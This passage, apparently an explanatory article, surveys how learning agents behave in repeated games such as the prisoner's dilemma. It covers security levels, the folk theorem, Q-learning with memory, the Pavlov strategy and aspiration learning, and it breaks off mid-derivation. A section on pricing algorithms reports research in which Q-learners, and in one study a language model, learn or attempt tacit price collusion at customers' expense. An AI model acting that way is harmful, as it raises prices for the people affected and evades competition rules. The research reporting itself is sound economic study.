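# Do learning agents settle on cooperation or on their security level in mixed-motive games?

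## What is a security level, and what counts as cooperation?

In a mixed-motive game, each player's result depends on what the others choose, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All of them gain by cooperating, but each has a reason to take advantage of the rest. For example, several robots may need the same resource, and all of them suffer if each tries to dominate it. Researchers in multi-agent learning have programs play such games and adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they receive. Sometimes the programs end up cooperating. Sometimes each gets only its security level, the payoff it could guarantee itself without any help from the others, and sometimes it gets less than that.

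The simplest setting is the repeated matrix game. Each player picks one of a few actions, all at the same moment, and a table (the matrix) fixes what each receives for every combination. The same players then face the same table again, for a large and unknown number of rounds, and what counts is the average payoff per round. The running example is a prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

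| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player one more point in that round than cooperating. The defector gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

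### The security level

A strategy is pure if it picks one action for certain and mixed if it picks among actions with set probabilities. To find a player's security level, take each of its strategies in turn, note the worst average payoff the others could inflict on it, and keep the best of these worst cases. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, write this as a maximin value:

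security level = max over own strategies of (min over the others' actions of own expected payoff)

In the running dilemma, a player can earn as little as 0 by cooperating but always earns at least 1 by defecting, so the security level is 1. Mixing the two actions cannot raise it, because a player that cooperates with probability *p* against a constant defector earns 1 − *p*, which is highest when *p* is zero.

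In other games, mixing can raise the security level considerably. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. A player that always shows the same side can lose every round, so its pure security level is 0. If it tosses the coin, it averages 0.5 against any opponent, and this is its mixed security level. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) uses the pure version because its learners did not know the payoff table and so could not compute the best mixture directly. A learner is secure if its long-run average payoff does not fall below its security level, whoever it plays. The pure version makes this a weaker standard, because even a learner that lost every round of matching pennies would count as secure.

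In some games the safe action is also the cooperative one, and in others it isn't. *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) gives payoffs for two more games, stag hunt and chicken. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets −5 and the other gets 3. Hunting hares guarantees at least 2, so the security level is 2. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and 1 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3.5. The security level is again 2, but a player secures it by swerving, which is also the cooperative action, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the safe action is to defect.

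### Which outcomes count as cooperative

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a single round of the running dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

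Efficiency alone is a poor definition of cooperation, because the outcome (4, 0), in which one player exploits the other in every round, is also efficient. But (4, 0) is not individually rational. An individually rational outcome gives every player at least its security level, and the exploited player gets 0 when it could have guaranteed itself 1. A wide range of outcomes meets both conditions, including some that are quite unequal. For example, if the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the row player defects, they average 3.5 and 1.5.

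To single out one point from this range, researchers mostly turn to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash considered two people who can gain by agreeing and who each get some fallback payoff if they do not, and laid down conditions for a fair bargain. No other available bargain should be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical they should gain equally. Striking out bargains they would not have chosen anyway should not change the one they choose. And since each person's payoffs have no natural unit, the answer should not depend on the units. Nash proved that only one rule fits: choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over the fallback. (A sum would not do, because doubling one person's units could change which sum is largest, whereas it doubles every product alike.)

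Crandall and Goodrich use the security levels as the fallback. In the running dilemma, the product of the players' gains over the fallback is then 2 × 2 = 4 for mutual cooperation and 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the lopsided arrangement. If the players take turns exploiting each other, they average 2 each, which is a gain of 1 each and a product of 1. Mutual cooperation has the largest product, so it is the Nash bargaining solution. Nash assumed highly rational bargainers who fully know each other's preferences, which learning programs usually do not. For these programs, the solution is a standard for judging results, and their design need not refer to it.

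The three reference points coincide in some games but not others. The table uses mixed-strategy security levels and lists pure-strategy equilibria where they exist.

| Game | Security level (each player) | One-shot Nash equilibrium | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Running prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Shapley's game | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
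| Stag hunt | 2 | 2, 2 or 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Chicken | 2 | 3.5, 2 or 2, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

Matching pennies is pure conflict, so there is nothing to cooperate about and a learner that holds its security level has done all it can against a competent opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium and the security level are the same, and a learner that finds the one-shot equilibrium has thereby stopped at its security level. The stag hunt is kinder, since cooperation is itself an equilibrium and the obstacle is only the risk of being alone with the stag. In chicken each pure equilibrium holds one player to its security level and pays the other more than the fair bargain would. (The stag hunt and chicken also have a mixed equilibrium each, worth about 2.9 and 2.7 per player.)

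In this literature, an outcome counts as cooperative because of the payoffs it brings over time, so players can cooperate without choosing an action labelled "cooperate". In Shapley's game, for example, each player has three actions and at most one player can score in any round. The players do best by taking turns winning.

### The folk theorem

Repetition changes what an equilibrium can be, because players can now answer each other's moves. According to the folk theorem, every feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player more than its security level is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future. (Game theorists knew the result before anyone wrote it down formally, hence the name.)

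The short proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) relies on a threat. The players follow the agreed pattern until one of them deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to the lowest payoff they can force on it. In the running dilemma, that means defecting forever. Suppose a player values each round at δ times the round before, with δ between 0 and 1. Continued cooperation is worth 3 per round. Defecting yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 4 − 3δ. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever δ is at least 1/3, which requires only modest patience. This holds only if there is no known last round. With a fixed and known end, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect throughout.

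The threat of permanent defection is credible here because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin dealt with this by limiting punishment to a set number of rounds, and proved that in two-player games credible threats support every individually rational outcome. The floor is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player. In two-player games it equals the mixed security level, but with three or more players it can be higher than that level unless the others can coordinate in secret.

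The theorem does little to predict what learners will do because it allows too many outcomes. In the repeated dilemma, mutual cooperation at (3, 3), the lopsided (3.5, 1.5), turn-taking at (2, 2) and mutual defection at (1, 1) are all equilibrium outcomes. Mutual defection is one because repeating a one-shot equilibrium is always an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that players already have the right strategies, including threats, but learners start without them. Crandall and Goodrich noted in 2005 that a learner can hardly tell whether it is playing its part of a repeated-game equilibrium while its partner is still learning too. The outcome learners reach must therefore depend on their learning rule and their partner.

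### Measuring how far a learner gets

To compare results across games, Crandall and Goodrich rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and compute a "level of compromise":

level of compromise = (average payoff − security level + 1) / (bargaining payoff − security level + 1)

The added 1 keeps the ratio defined in games such as matching pennies, where the bargaining payoff equals the security level. In the dilemma used as the running example, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives a security level of 0.25 and a bargaining payoff of 0.75. Mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. A player that cooperates forever with a constant defector scores 0.5, and the defector scores 1.17.

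As that last figure shows, the measure tracks one player's success, so a score above 1 can mean that the partner is doing badly. The score that corresponds to the security level also varies between games. It is 0.67 in the dilemma, but about 0.95 in a game with a bargaining payoff of 0.60 and a security level of 0.55. A learner scoring 0.9 in that game is doing worse than it could have done alone. Averages over many games can hide this.

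A learner can fail in two ways. It can stop at its security level when more was available, as two defectors do at 1 each, or it can average less than its security level, as the lone cooperator does at 0. In the first case the players miss a joint gain, but neither gets less than it could have secured by itself. In the second, the player would have done better by ignoring its partner. Only one player at a time can fall below its security level in the running dilemma, since the two payoffs never add up to less than 2. In chicken both can, because two drivers who never swerve get 1 each when either could have guaranteed itself 2.

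### Learners and what they can observe

A learning agent is a program that chooses an action each round and adjusts how it chooses based on the payoffs it receives. What else it observes varies between experiments, so results from one setting don't automatically apply to another. In the setting with the least information, which Crandall and Goodrich call a minimal information environment, the learner knows its own actions and payoffs but may not know that other players exist. In the 2011 setting, it also observes everyone's actions and knows its own payoff table, but not the other players' payoffs.

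A player that doesn't know the others' payoffs is at a serious disadvantage. Crandall and Goodrich give the example of a player whose own four possible payoffs are 0.3, 1, 0 and 0.7. Those numbers are consistent with a game of pure conflict, a game in which both players always receive the same amount, and a mixed-motive game, so the player cannot tell from its own payoffs whether offering to compromise makes sense. Its environment also changes, because each learner's behaviour is part of the other's environment. An action that earned a high payoff earlier may earn a low one now because the partner has adapted.

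Much of the evidence comes from self-play, in which a learner meets copies of the same learning algorithm. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, argue that a good learner should reach a Pareto-efficient outcome in self-play and that selfish agents should not be able to exploit it. Meeting either requirement alone is trivial, but meeting both is difficult. A program that always cooperates meets the first, earning 3 per round against its copy, but earns 0 against a defector. One that always defects meets the second because it never averages less than 1, but it earns only 1 against its copy. Success in self-play is also weak evidence of how a learner will do against agents unlike itself, since copies usually share their settings as well as their rule.

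A fixed strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, illustrates the tension. It repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In the running dilemma, payoffs of 3 and 4 count as good, and 0 and 1 count as bad. When a learner sets this dividing line for itself, the line is called its aspiration level. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) ran evolutionary simulations in which varied populations of probabilistic strategies competed and mutated. Pavlov did unexpectedly well. Its rival, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, had done outstandingly in Robert Axelrod's earlier computer tournaments.

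Pavlov recovers from mistakes better than tit-for-tat. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the defector gets 4 and keeps defecting, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both get 1, so both switch again, and they are cooperating two rounds after the mistake. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other, averaging 2 each per round, until another accident interrupts the pattern.

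Pavlov fares much worse against a constant defector. When it defects, it gets 1, which counts as bad, so it switches to cooperation. It then gets 0, which is also bad, so it switches back. This cycle never ends, and Pavlov averages 0.5 per round, half of what it could guarantee by always defecting.

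## Do agents that simply maximise reward learn to cooperate?

The simplest learners, called independent learners, treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment and try to maximise their own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up in mutual defection. The main exceptions are learners that remember the previous round, because each player's move can then affect its partner's next move.

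### Learners that ignore history

Suppose the row player cooperates with probability *p* in every round and the other player with probability *q*, and neither takes any account of earlier rounds. Weighting each payoff in the running dilemma by its probability gives the row player's expected payoff:

3*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* − *p*

The terms in *pq* cancel, so the slope with respect to *p* is −1 for every value of *q*. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 costs the player 0.1 per round, whether its partner always cooperates or always defects. A policy gradient learner changes its probabilities in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, so here it lowers *p* until it never cooperates. (Many programs adjust a parameter θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), instead of *p* itself. The slope is then −*p*(1 − *p*), which makes learning slower near 0 and 1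 but never changes its direction.)

If two such learners start at 0.5, each earns 2 per round. At every step, each learner gains by lowering its own probability of cooperating, given what the other is doing. But it loses three times as much when its partner does the same, so both end up earning 1 per round.

This result depends on the partner ignoring history. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so its cooperation rate *q* equals the learner's own rate *p*. The learner's average payoff becomes 1 + 2*p*, and its slope in *p* is now +2. A learner that measured its payoff over long stretches of play with tit-for-tat would therefore learn to cooperate, with no change to its goal.

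### What no-regret learners guarantee

A learner's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by always playing its best single action against the other player's actual moves, minus the total it did earn. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T* against any opponent, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Algorithms with this property exist, and they generally have to randomise.

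A learner whose average regret vanishes earns at least its security level in the long run. Let *v* be the mixed security level. By definition, the maximin mixture would have averaged at least *v* against any sequence of moves. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so at least one of those actions would also have averaged *v* or more against the same moves. The learner's own average is therefore at least *v* minus regret/*T*, and regret/*T* goes to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. In matching pennies, for example, either "always heads" or "always tails" would have won at least half of the rounds, so the learner also wins at least about half in the long run.

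In the prisoner's dilemma, the same property rules out lasting cooperation. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so "always defect" is the best single action in hindsight. It would have earned one extra point in each round in which the learner cooperated. Regret therefore equals the number of cooperative moves, and regret/*T* is the share of rounds in which the learner cooperated. For a no-regret learner, this share goes to zero. When two such learners play each other, their average payoffs approach 1 each, which is their security level.

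A problem with regret is that it holds the other player's moves fixed, although they might have changed if the learner had acted differently. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates earns 3 per round but has a regret of 1 per round, because defecting against all those cooperative moves would have earned 4. A player that always defects earns 4 once and then 1 forever, but has no regret, because cooperating against the same moves would have earned less. Regret therefore rates the player earning 1 above the player earning 3. It is a sensible standard when the opponent's moves do not depend on the learner's. Against a partner that responds, low regret still protects the learner's security level, but the learner may have missed a large gain.

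### Q-learning and memory of the last round

Q-learning is the algorithm that most of this literature studies. The learner keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation, or state, *s* and each action *a*. The entry estimates the total future payoff of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each round, the learner moves one entry towards what it has just experienced. Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, write the rule as:

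*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the payoff just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions *b* available there. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry. The discount factor γ has the same role as δ in the folk theorem. In the common ε-greedy version, the learner usually takes the action with the highest entry but picks one at random with a small probability ε, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

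A learner with no memory has only one state, so its table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The term for future reward is therefore the same for both actions. Against a partner that cooperates at a steady rate, the entry for defecting settles one point above the entry for cooperating, as in the gradient calculation.

A learner that remembers the last round has four states and eight entries in its Q-table. If its partner also remembers the last round, defecting leads to a different state, where the partner may behave differently, and the table can reflect any reward lost as a result. Q-learning still treats the partner as part of the environment, but that environment now responds to the learner's actions.

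The next table lists what five strategies do after each possible round. In each pair of letters, the player's own move comes first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Tit-for-tat | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | D | C | C | C | D |
| CD | D | D | D | D | D |
| DC | D | D | D | C | D |
| DD | D | D | C | D | C |

Only the first three can be stable when both players use the same strategy and each keeps learning its best reply to the other. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) restates this result and proves that the three remain stable when the players can remember more rounds. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) gives a way to find every stable pair of pure strategies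 by mapping which strategies are best replies to which.

Tit-for-tat fails because it depends on the partner's last move, while the best reply to it depends only on the learner's own last move, which is all that a tit-for-tat partner responds to. In the running dilemma, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, provided γ is above 1/3. Grim trigger can be stable but is fragile, because a single random defection ends cooperation, which restarts only if both players cooperate by accident at the same time.

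Pavlov recovers from accidents, so the important question is when it can resist deliberate defection. A player that defects once against a cooperating Pavlov partner and then returns to Pavlov earns 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 3 in both rounds. Deviating is worse if

4 + γ < 3 + 3γ, which means γ > 0.5.

For general payoffs, the threshold for γ is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, here (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. This is higher than the 1/3 that sufficed under the threat of permanent defection, because Pavlov punishes for only one round. A constant defector earns 4 and 1 in alternate rounds against Pavlov, which beats steady cooperation only if γ is below the same threshold.

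### Early experiments

Learners may not find a cooperative strategy even when it is stable. Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran one of the first large sets of experiments on this question in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their Q-learners learned to play well against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, but had trouble against other learners, whose behaviour kept changing. Learners did best when they had a longer memory of past moves, stored their estimates in a lookup table rather than a neural network, and explored for longer.

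Kimbrough and Lu gave two Q-learners a memory of one round and had them play 200,000 rounds, 100 times for each set of payoffs. In one family of games, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 3 − *d* for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 + *d* and its partner got nothing. For values of *d* up to 1, the ε-greedy learners defected together in at least 97% of the final rounds. Mutual cooperation never exceeded 43% for any value of *d* or either method of exploration.

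The Pavlov threshold helps to explain this poor showing. In these games, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both *d*, so the threshold is 1. Kimbrough and Lu's learners had a discount factor of 0.95, so Pavlov was never stable for them and they could not achieve the most robust form of cooperation, whatever they learned. Their results are therefore weak evidence about dilemmas like the running example, where the threshold is 0.5.

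### From always defecting to Pavlov

For many years the evidence on Q-learners with memory came almost entirely from simulations. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners that begin by always defecting can end up playing Pavlov. Their proof assumes strict self-play, in which both players act from one shared Q-table.

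The theorem requires the payoffs to form a prisoner's dilemma in which steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The discount factor γ must exceed the Pavlov threshold, and the exploration rate ε must be low enough that Pavlov remains stable despite the random moves. For the running example of the dilemma, the formulas limit ε to about 0.11 when γ is 0.95 and about 0.035 when γ is 0.6.

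The last condition concerns the initial values in the table, which must be optimistic about cooperation, though only within limits. For the running dilemma with γ = 0.6, the requirements come to this:

- The entry for cooperating after mutual defection starts between 2.5 and 4.375. The lower figure is the value of mutual defection forever, 1/(1 − γ).
- The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts between 4.375 and 7.5. The upper figure is the value of mutual cooperation forever, 3/(1 − γ).
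- The entry for defecting after mutual defection starts below the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

The middle figure, 4.375, is the value of an endless alternation between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection.

To illustrate the argument, suppose the players make no random moves and have a learning rate of 0.1. After mutual defection, the entries start at 4 for defecting and 3.5 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they start at 6.5 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. Defecting has the higher entry in both states, so the players begin by defecting.

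1. Both players defect and receive 1 each time. The entry for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 4 towards 2.5, its true value. After ten rounds it has dropped below 3.5, and the players try cooperation instead.
2. They now follow the lose-shift strategy: they cooperate after mutual defection, but after mutual cooperation they still defect. Play alternates between the two. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks from 6.5 towards 4.375, because each such defection leads to a round that pays only 1. After four more rounds it has dropped below 6.
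3. The players now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which makes the strategy Pavlov. Each further round pays 3, and the entry for cooperating climbs from 6 towards 7.5. Nothing pushes them away again.

The learners initially overestimate the value of defecting. As they defect and receive only 1 per round, that estimate falls below their still untested estimate for cooperating, so they switch. If the initial entry for cooperating after mutual defection were below 2.5, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the players would never stop defecting.

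Random moves complicate the proof because they change entries that the greedy path leaves unchanged. Bertrand and colleagues show that one round can shift an entry only by an amount proportional to the learning rate. If the learning rate and ε are both small, the few random moves are therefore very unlikely to change the order of events. The result then holds with high probability, but in a slightly weaker form, in which the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift. Lose-shift is at best half-cooperative, with an average payoff of 2 per round in the running dilemma.

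In simulations, Bertrand and colleagues also found that smaller values of ε and the learning rate made cooperation more likely, and that it disappeared at ε = 0.2. They got similar behaviour from deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, after training the network against an opponent that moved at random. But the settings in these experiments favoured Pavlov. The payoffs gave a threshold of only 0.125, and the discount factor was 0.6.

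Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is self-play. Two players that share a table and make no random moves always switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither ever has to cooperate alone. With separate tables, one player would usually switch first, receive 0 and lower its estimate of cooperation's value. The proof therefore leaves out the risk of cooperating alone, which makes the prisoner's dilemma hard.

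### Learners with separate tables

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied two learners that each have their own table. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that estimates future reward by averaging over the actions the learner would take, including random ones, instead of assuming it will take the best one. One of the paper's two dilemmas is nearly a rescaled version of the running example, with the same threshold of 0.5 and a milder loss for a lone cooperator.

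The first test removed the noise from learning, so that each update followed the exact average result of the current strategies. Starting from random tables, at most 40–50% of pairs reached Pavlov, and only when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. With larger values of either, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection. When each player instead jumped straight to its best reply, at most 1.6% of starting points led to Pavlov.

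Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the noise by having the learners update from a limited sample of rounds, so that luck affected their estimates. The share of pairs that played Pavlov climbed above 80%. They hypothesise that bad luck dislodges learners from defection more easily than from Pavlov. In their simulations, the share of pairs stuck in defection rose and then fell, while the share playing Pavlov kept growing.

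This is better evidence that independent learners can find cooperation than the self-play theorem is, but they take a very long time to do so. Learners that updated after every round took about a million rounds, while those that collected several thousand rounds before each update took about a hundred thousand. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation because their trials were too short and included too little exploration. If so, the two sets of results don't conflict, but learners that meet for only a few thousand rounds are unlikely to learn to cooperate this way.

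### Pricing algorithms

Economists became interested in Q-learning because sellers increasingly let software set their prices. Two competing sellers face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation means colluding to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Both earn more if they collude, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists published the best-known experiment in 2020. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes it in detail and repeats it. Two simulated firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices in each period. Each firm's Q-learner remembers both prices from the previous period, which makes 225 states. It explores a lot at first, then less and less until it stops.

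In this market, the one-shot Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.93. The demand formula implies that each firm earns a profit of about 0.22 at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. A firm can guarantee itself about 0.20 even if its rival always charges the lowest price available, so the Nash profit is only slightly above the security level.

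Calvano's Q-learners settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 1,024 new pairs, whose prices averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

Bertrand and colleagues also cite evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. This fits with the programs learning to collude, but margins alone cannot show how they do it.

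Calvano et al. forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the old, high level. Calvano et al. took this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and thought it was the mechanism that kept prices high. The pattern is much like that of two Pavlov players after an accidental defection. If they are right, the Q-learners have found the kind of strategy the folk theorem relies on.

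Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern in about 98% of their pairs but concluded that it is not evidence of punishment. They switched off learning, froze the tables and tested them in several ways:

- They forced one firm to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival again cut its price, although a higher price does it no harm. Earlier researchers had seen this as well.
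- They traced every possible state forward. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so play would have returned there after any disturbance.
- They paired the frozen agents with a program that keeps its price high until the other firm undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it, and they never went back to cooperating.
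- They computed each agent's best possible strategy against its frozen partner. A single price cut didn't pay in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and his co-authors had found. But the best plan of deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average.

The last test is the most damaging, because in an equilibrium no player can gain by deviating. The pricing agents can, whereas two Pavlov players in the running dilemma cannot when γ exceeds 0.5. The size of the tables is a likely reason. A Q-learner in the dilemma has eight entries and tries all of them many times if it keeps exploring. A pricing agent has 3,375 entries and stops exploring, so it hardly ever tests most of them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices stay high because neither firm ever tries the profitable deviations. They add that the table was big enough to hold a real punishment strategy, since they could write one in by hand.

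However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their agents for a fixed two million steps, whereas Calvano's agents trained until their behaviour was stable. When they trained five pairs by Calvano's rule, the gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. An incentive to deviate remained, but five pairs are too few to say how much of it would persist after longer training.

### Do high prices survive new conditions?

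Researchers disagree about how far these results extend beyond two identical Q-learners that train together. The clearest evidence comes from tests with unfamiliar partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs that had stopped learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The agents had the same algorithm, settings and amount of training, and differed only in whom they had trained with, so the higher prices depended on the particular pair. Calvano and his co-authors had already tested new pairings in which the agents kept learning. The extra profit from collusion fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible maximum, then partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands of further periods.

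The timing of price changes also matters. In most experiments, both firms change their prices at the same moment, which rarely happens in real shops. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let each firm update at random times and varied how often the two updates coincided.

They began with Q-learners that have no memory. Earlier work had shown that even these can keep prices high for part of the time, which seems to contradict the argument that memoryless learners defect. This happens because the two firms' estimates of what each price earns move together. In a market with only two prices, charging the high price amounts to cooperating and charging the low price to defecting. When both firms charge the low price, they earn little, and their estimates for it fall. Their estimates for the high price stay the same, because Q-learning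 updates only the estimate for the action taken. Eventually both firms estimate that the low price earns less than the high one, and they switch to the high price at about the same time. They earn well until one of them explores the low price and the cycle starts again.

This cooperation depends on both firms switching prices together. Conjeaud and colleagues had two such firms update simultaneously for 100,000 steps, then independently. When one firm raised its price after that change, its rival was still charging the low one, and the pair ended up defecting most of the time. In a market with 20 prices, memoryless learners that updated independently also stayed at about the competitive level.

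With memory, the result depended on what the firms could see. If each firm could see its rival's current price when it updated its own, collusion stayed strong even when the firms' timing was fully independent. If it saw only the rival's average price since its own last update, collusion needed frequent simultaneous updates, and without them the firms did barely better than programs that set prices at random. Conjeaud and colleagues also report punishment schemes wherever collusion was strong. But they identified these schemes from how the firms reacted to price cuts, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's tests show that such reactions can occur without making deviation unprofitable, so the finding about punishment is less well supported than the finding about prices.

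A different algorithm can also strengthen collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes learners more advanced than Q-learning, which use the fact that neighbouring prices have similar effects. In some runs, they learned collusive prices much faster than Calvano's agents did, and each firm's strategy was a best response to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that nearly all of their Q-learning pairs lacked this property, so their negative result may be specific to Q-learning with a large table. However, Conjeaud and colleagues cite work in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learners without colluding. A better learner may reach a cooperative equilibrium sooner, but it may also find a profitable deviation that a Q-learner never tries.

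Results are also mixed when different kinds of agents play each other. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes that collusion can increase when firms use different pricing technology. In contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learner with a language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and found no sustained collusion in ten runs, either when the Q-learner continued to learn or when its table was frozen. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. However, each run lasted only 1,000 periods, and Q-learners have typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to learn to cooperate even with each other.

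## How can an aspiration level lead learners to cooperate?

Q-learners need a memory of the last round to cooperate, and usually hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. A much simpler learner only checks whether its last payoff met its aspiration level, a standard that it adjusts as it plays. Two such learners can reach mutual cooperation in about ten rounds, even without any information that another player exists. This works because, when both have moderate aspirations, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that meets them both. If both aspirations are very low, however, the learners can settle on mutual defection.

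### The aspiration rule

After each round, the learner does two things:

1. If its payoff was at least as high as its aspiration level, it repeats its action in the next round. If not, it tries another.
2. It moves its aspiration level towards the payoff it has just received:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration change more slowly. If a player with an aspiration of 2 receives nothing, its aspiration falls to 1.98 when λ is 0.99 and to 1 when λ is 0.5. The aspiration is a running average of past payoffs in which recent ones count most.

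The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, in which a decision-maker searches through the options until one meets its aspiration level, instead of looking for the best. In a related model from 1955, the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller described learning as a change in probabilities. A satisfactory result makes the last action more likely next time, and an unsatisfactory one makes it less likely. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) applied this kind of learning to two players who meet repeatedly in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*.

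The version with a moving aspiration level goes back to *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998). Its players have only two actions, so trying another action means switching to the other one. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the rule to any number of actions by having an unsatisfied player pick at random from all of them, including the one it just used. Crandall and Goodrich call this version the S-algorithm. Pavlov follows nearly the same rule, but its aspiration level is fixed and it always switches when unsatisfied.

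### Two learners in the running dilemma

The payoffs in the running dilemma are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. Which outcomes satisfy both players depends on their aspirations:

| Both aspirations | Outcomes that satisfy both players |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four |
| From 0 to 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| From 1 to 3 | Mutual cooperation |
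| Above 3 | None |

(An aspiration exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower range, because a payoff equal to the aspiration is good enough.)

Suppose both aspirations are fixed for now at levels between 1 and 3. Two players who cooperate are both satisfied, so they cooperate again. After mutual defection neither is satisfied, so both choose at random, and all four outcomes are equally likely in the next round. After one-sided defection, the defector is satisfied with its payoff of 4 and defects again, while its partner chooses at random. The next round is then equally likely to bring the same outcome or mutual defection.

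Mutual cooperation is therefore the only resting point. Let *D* be the average number of rounds needed to reach it from mutual defection, and *E* the number from one-sided defection. Then

*D* = 1 + ½*E* + ¼*D*

*E* = 1 + ½*E* + ½*D*

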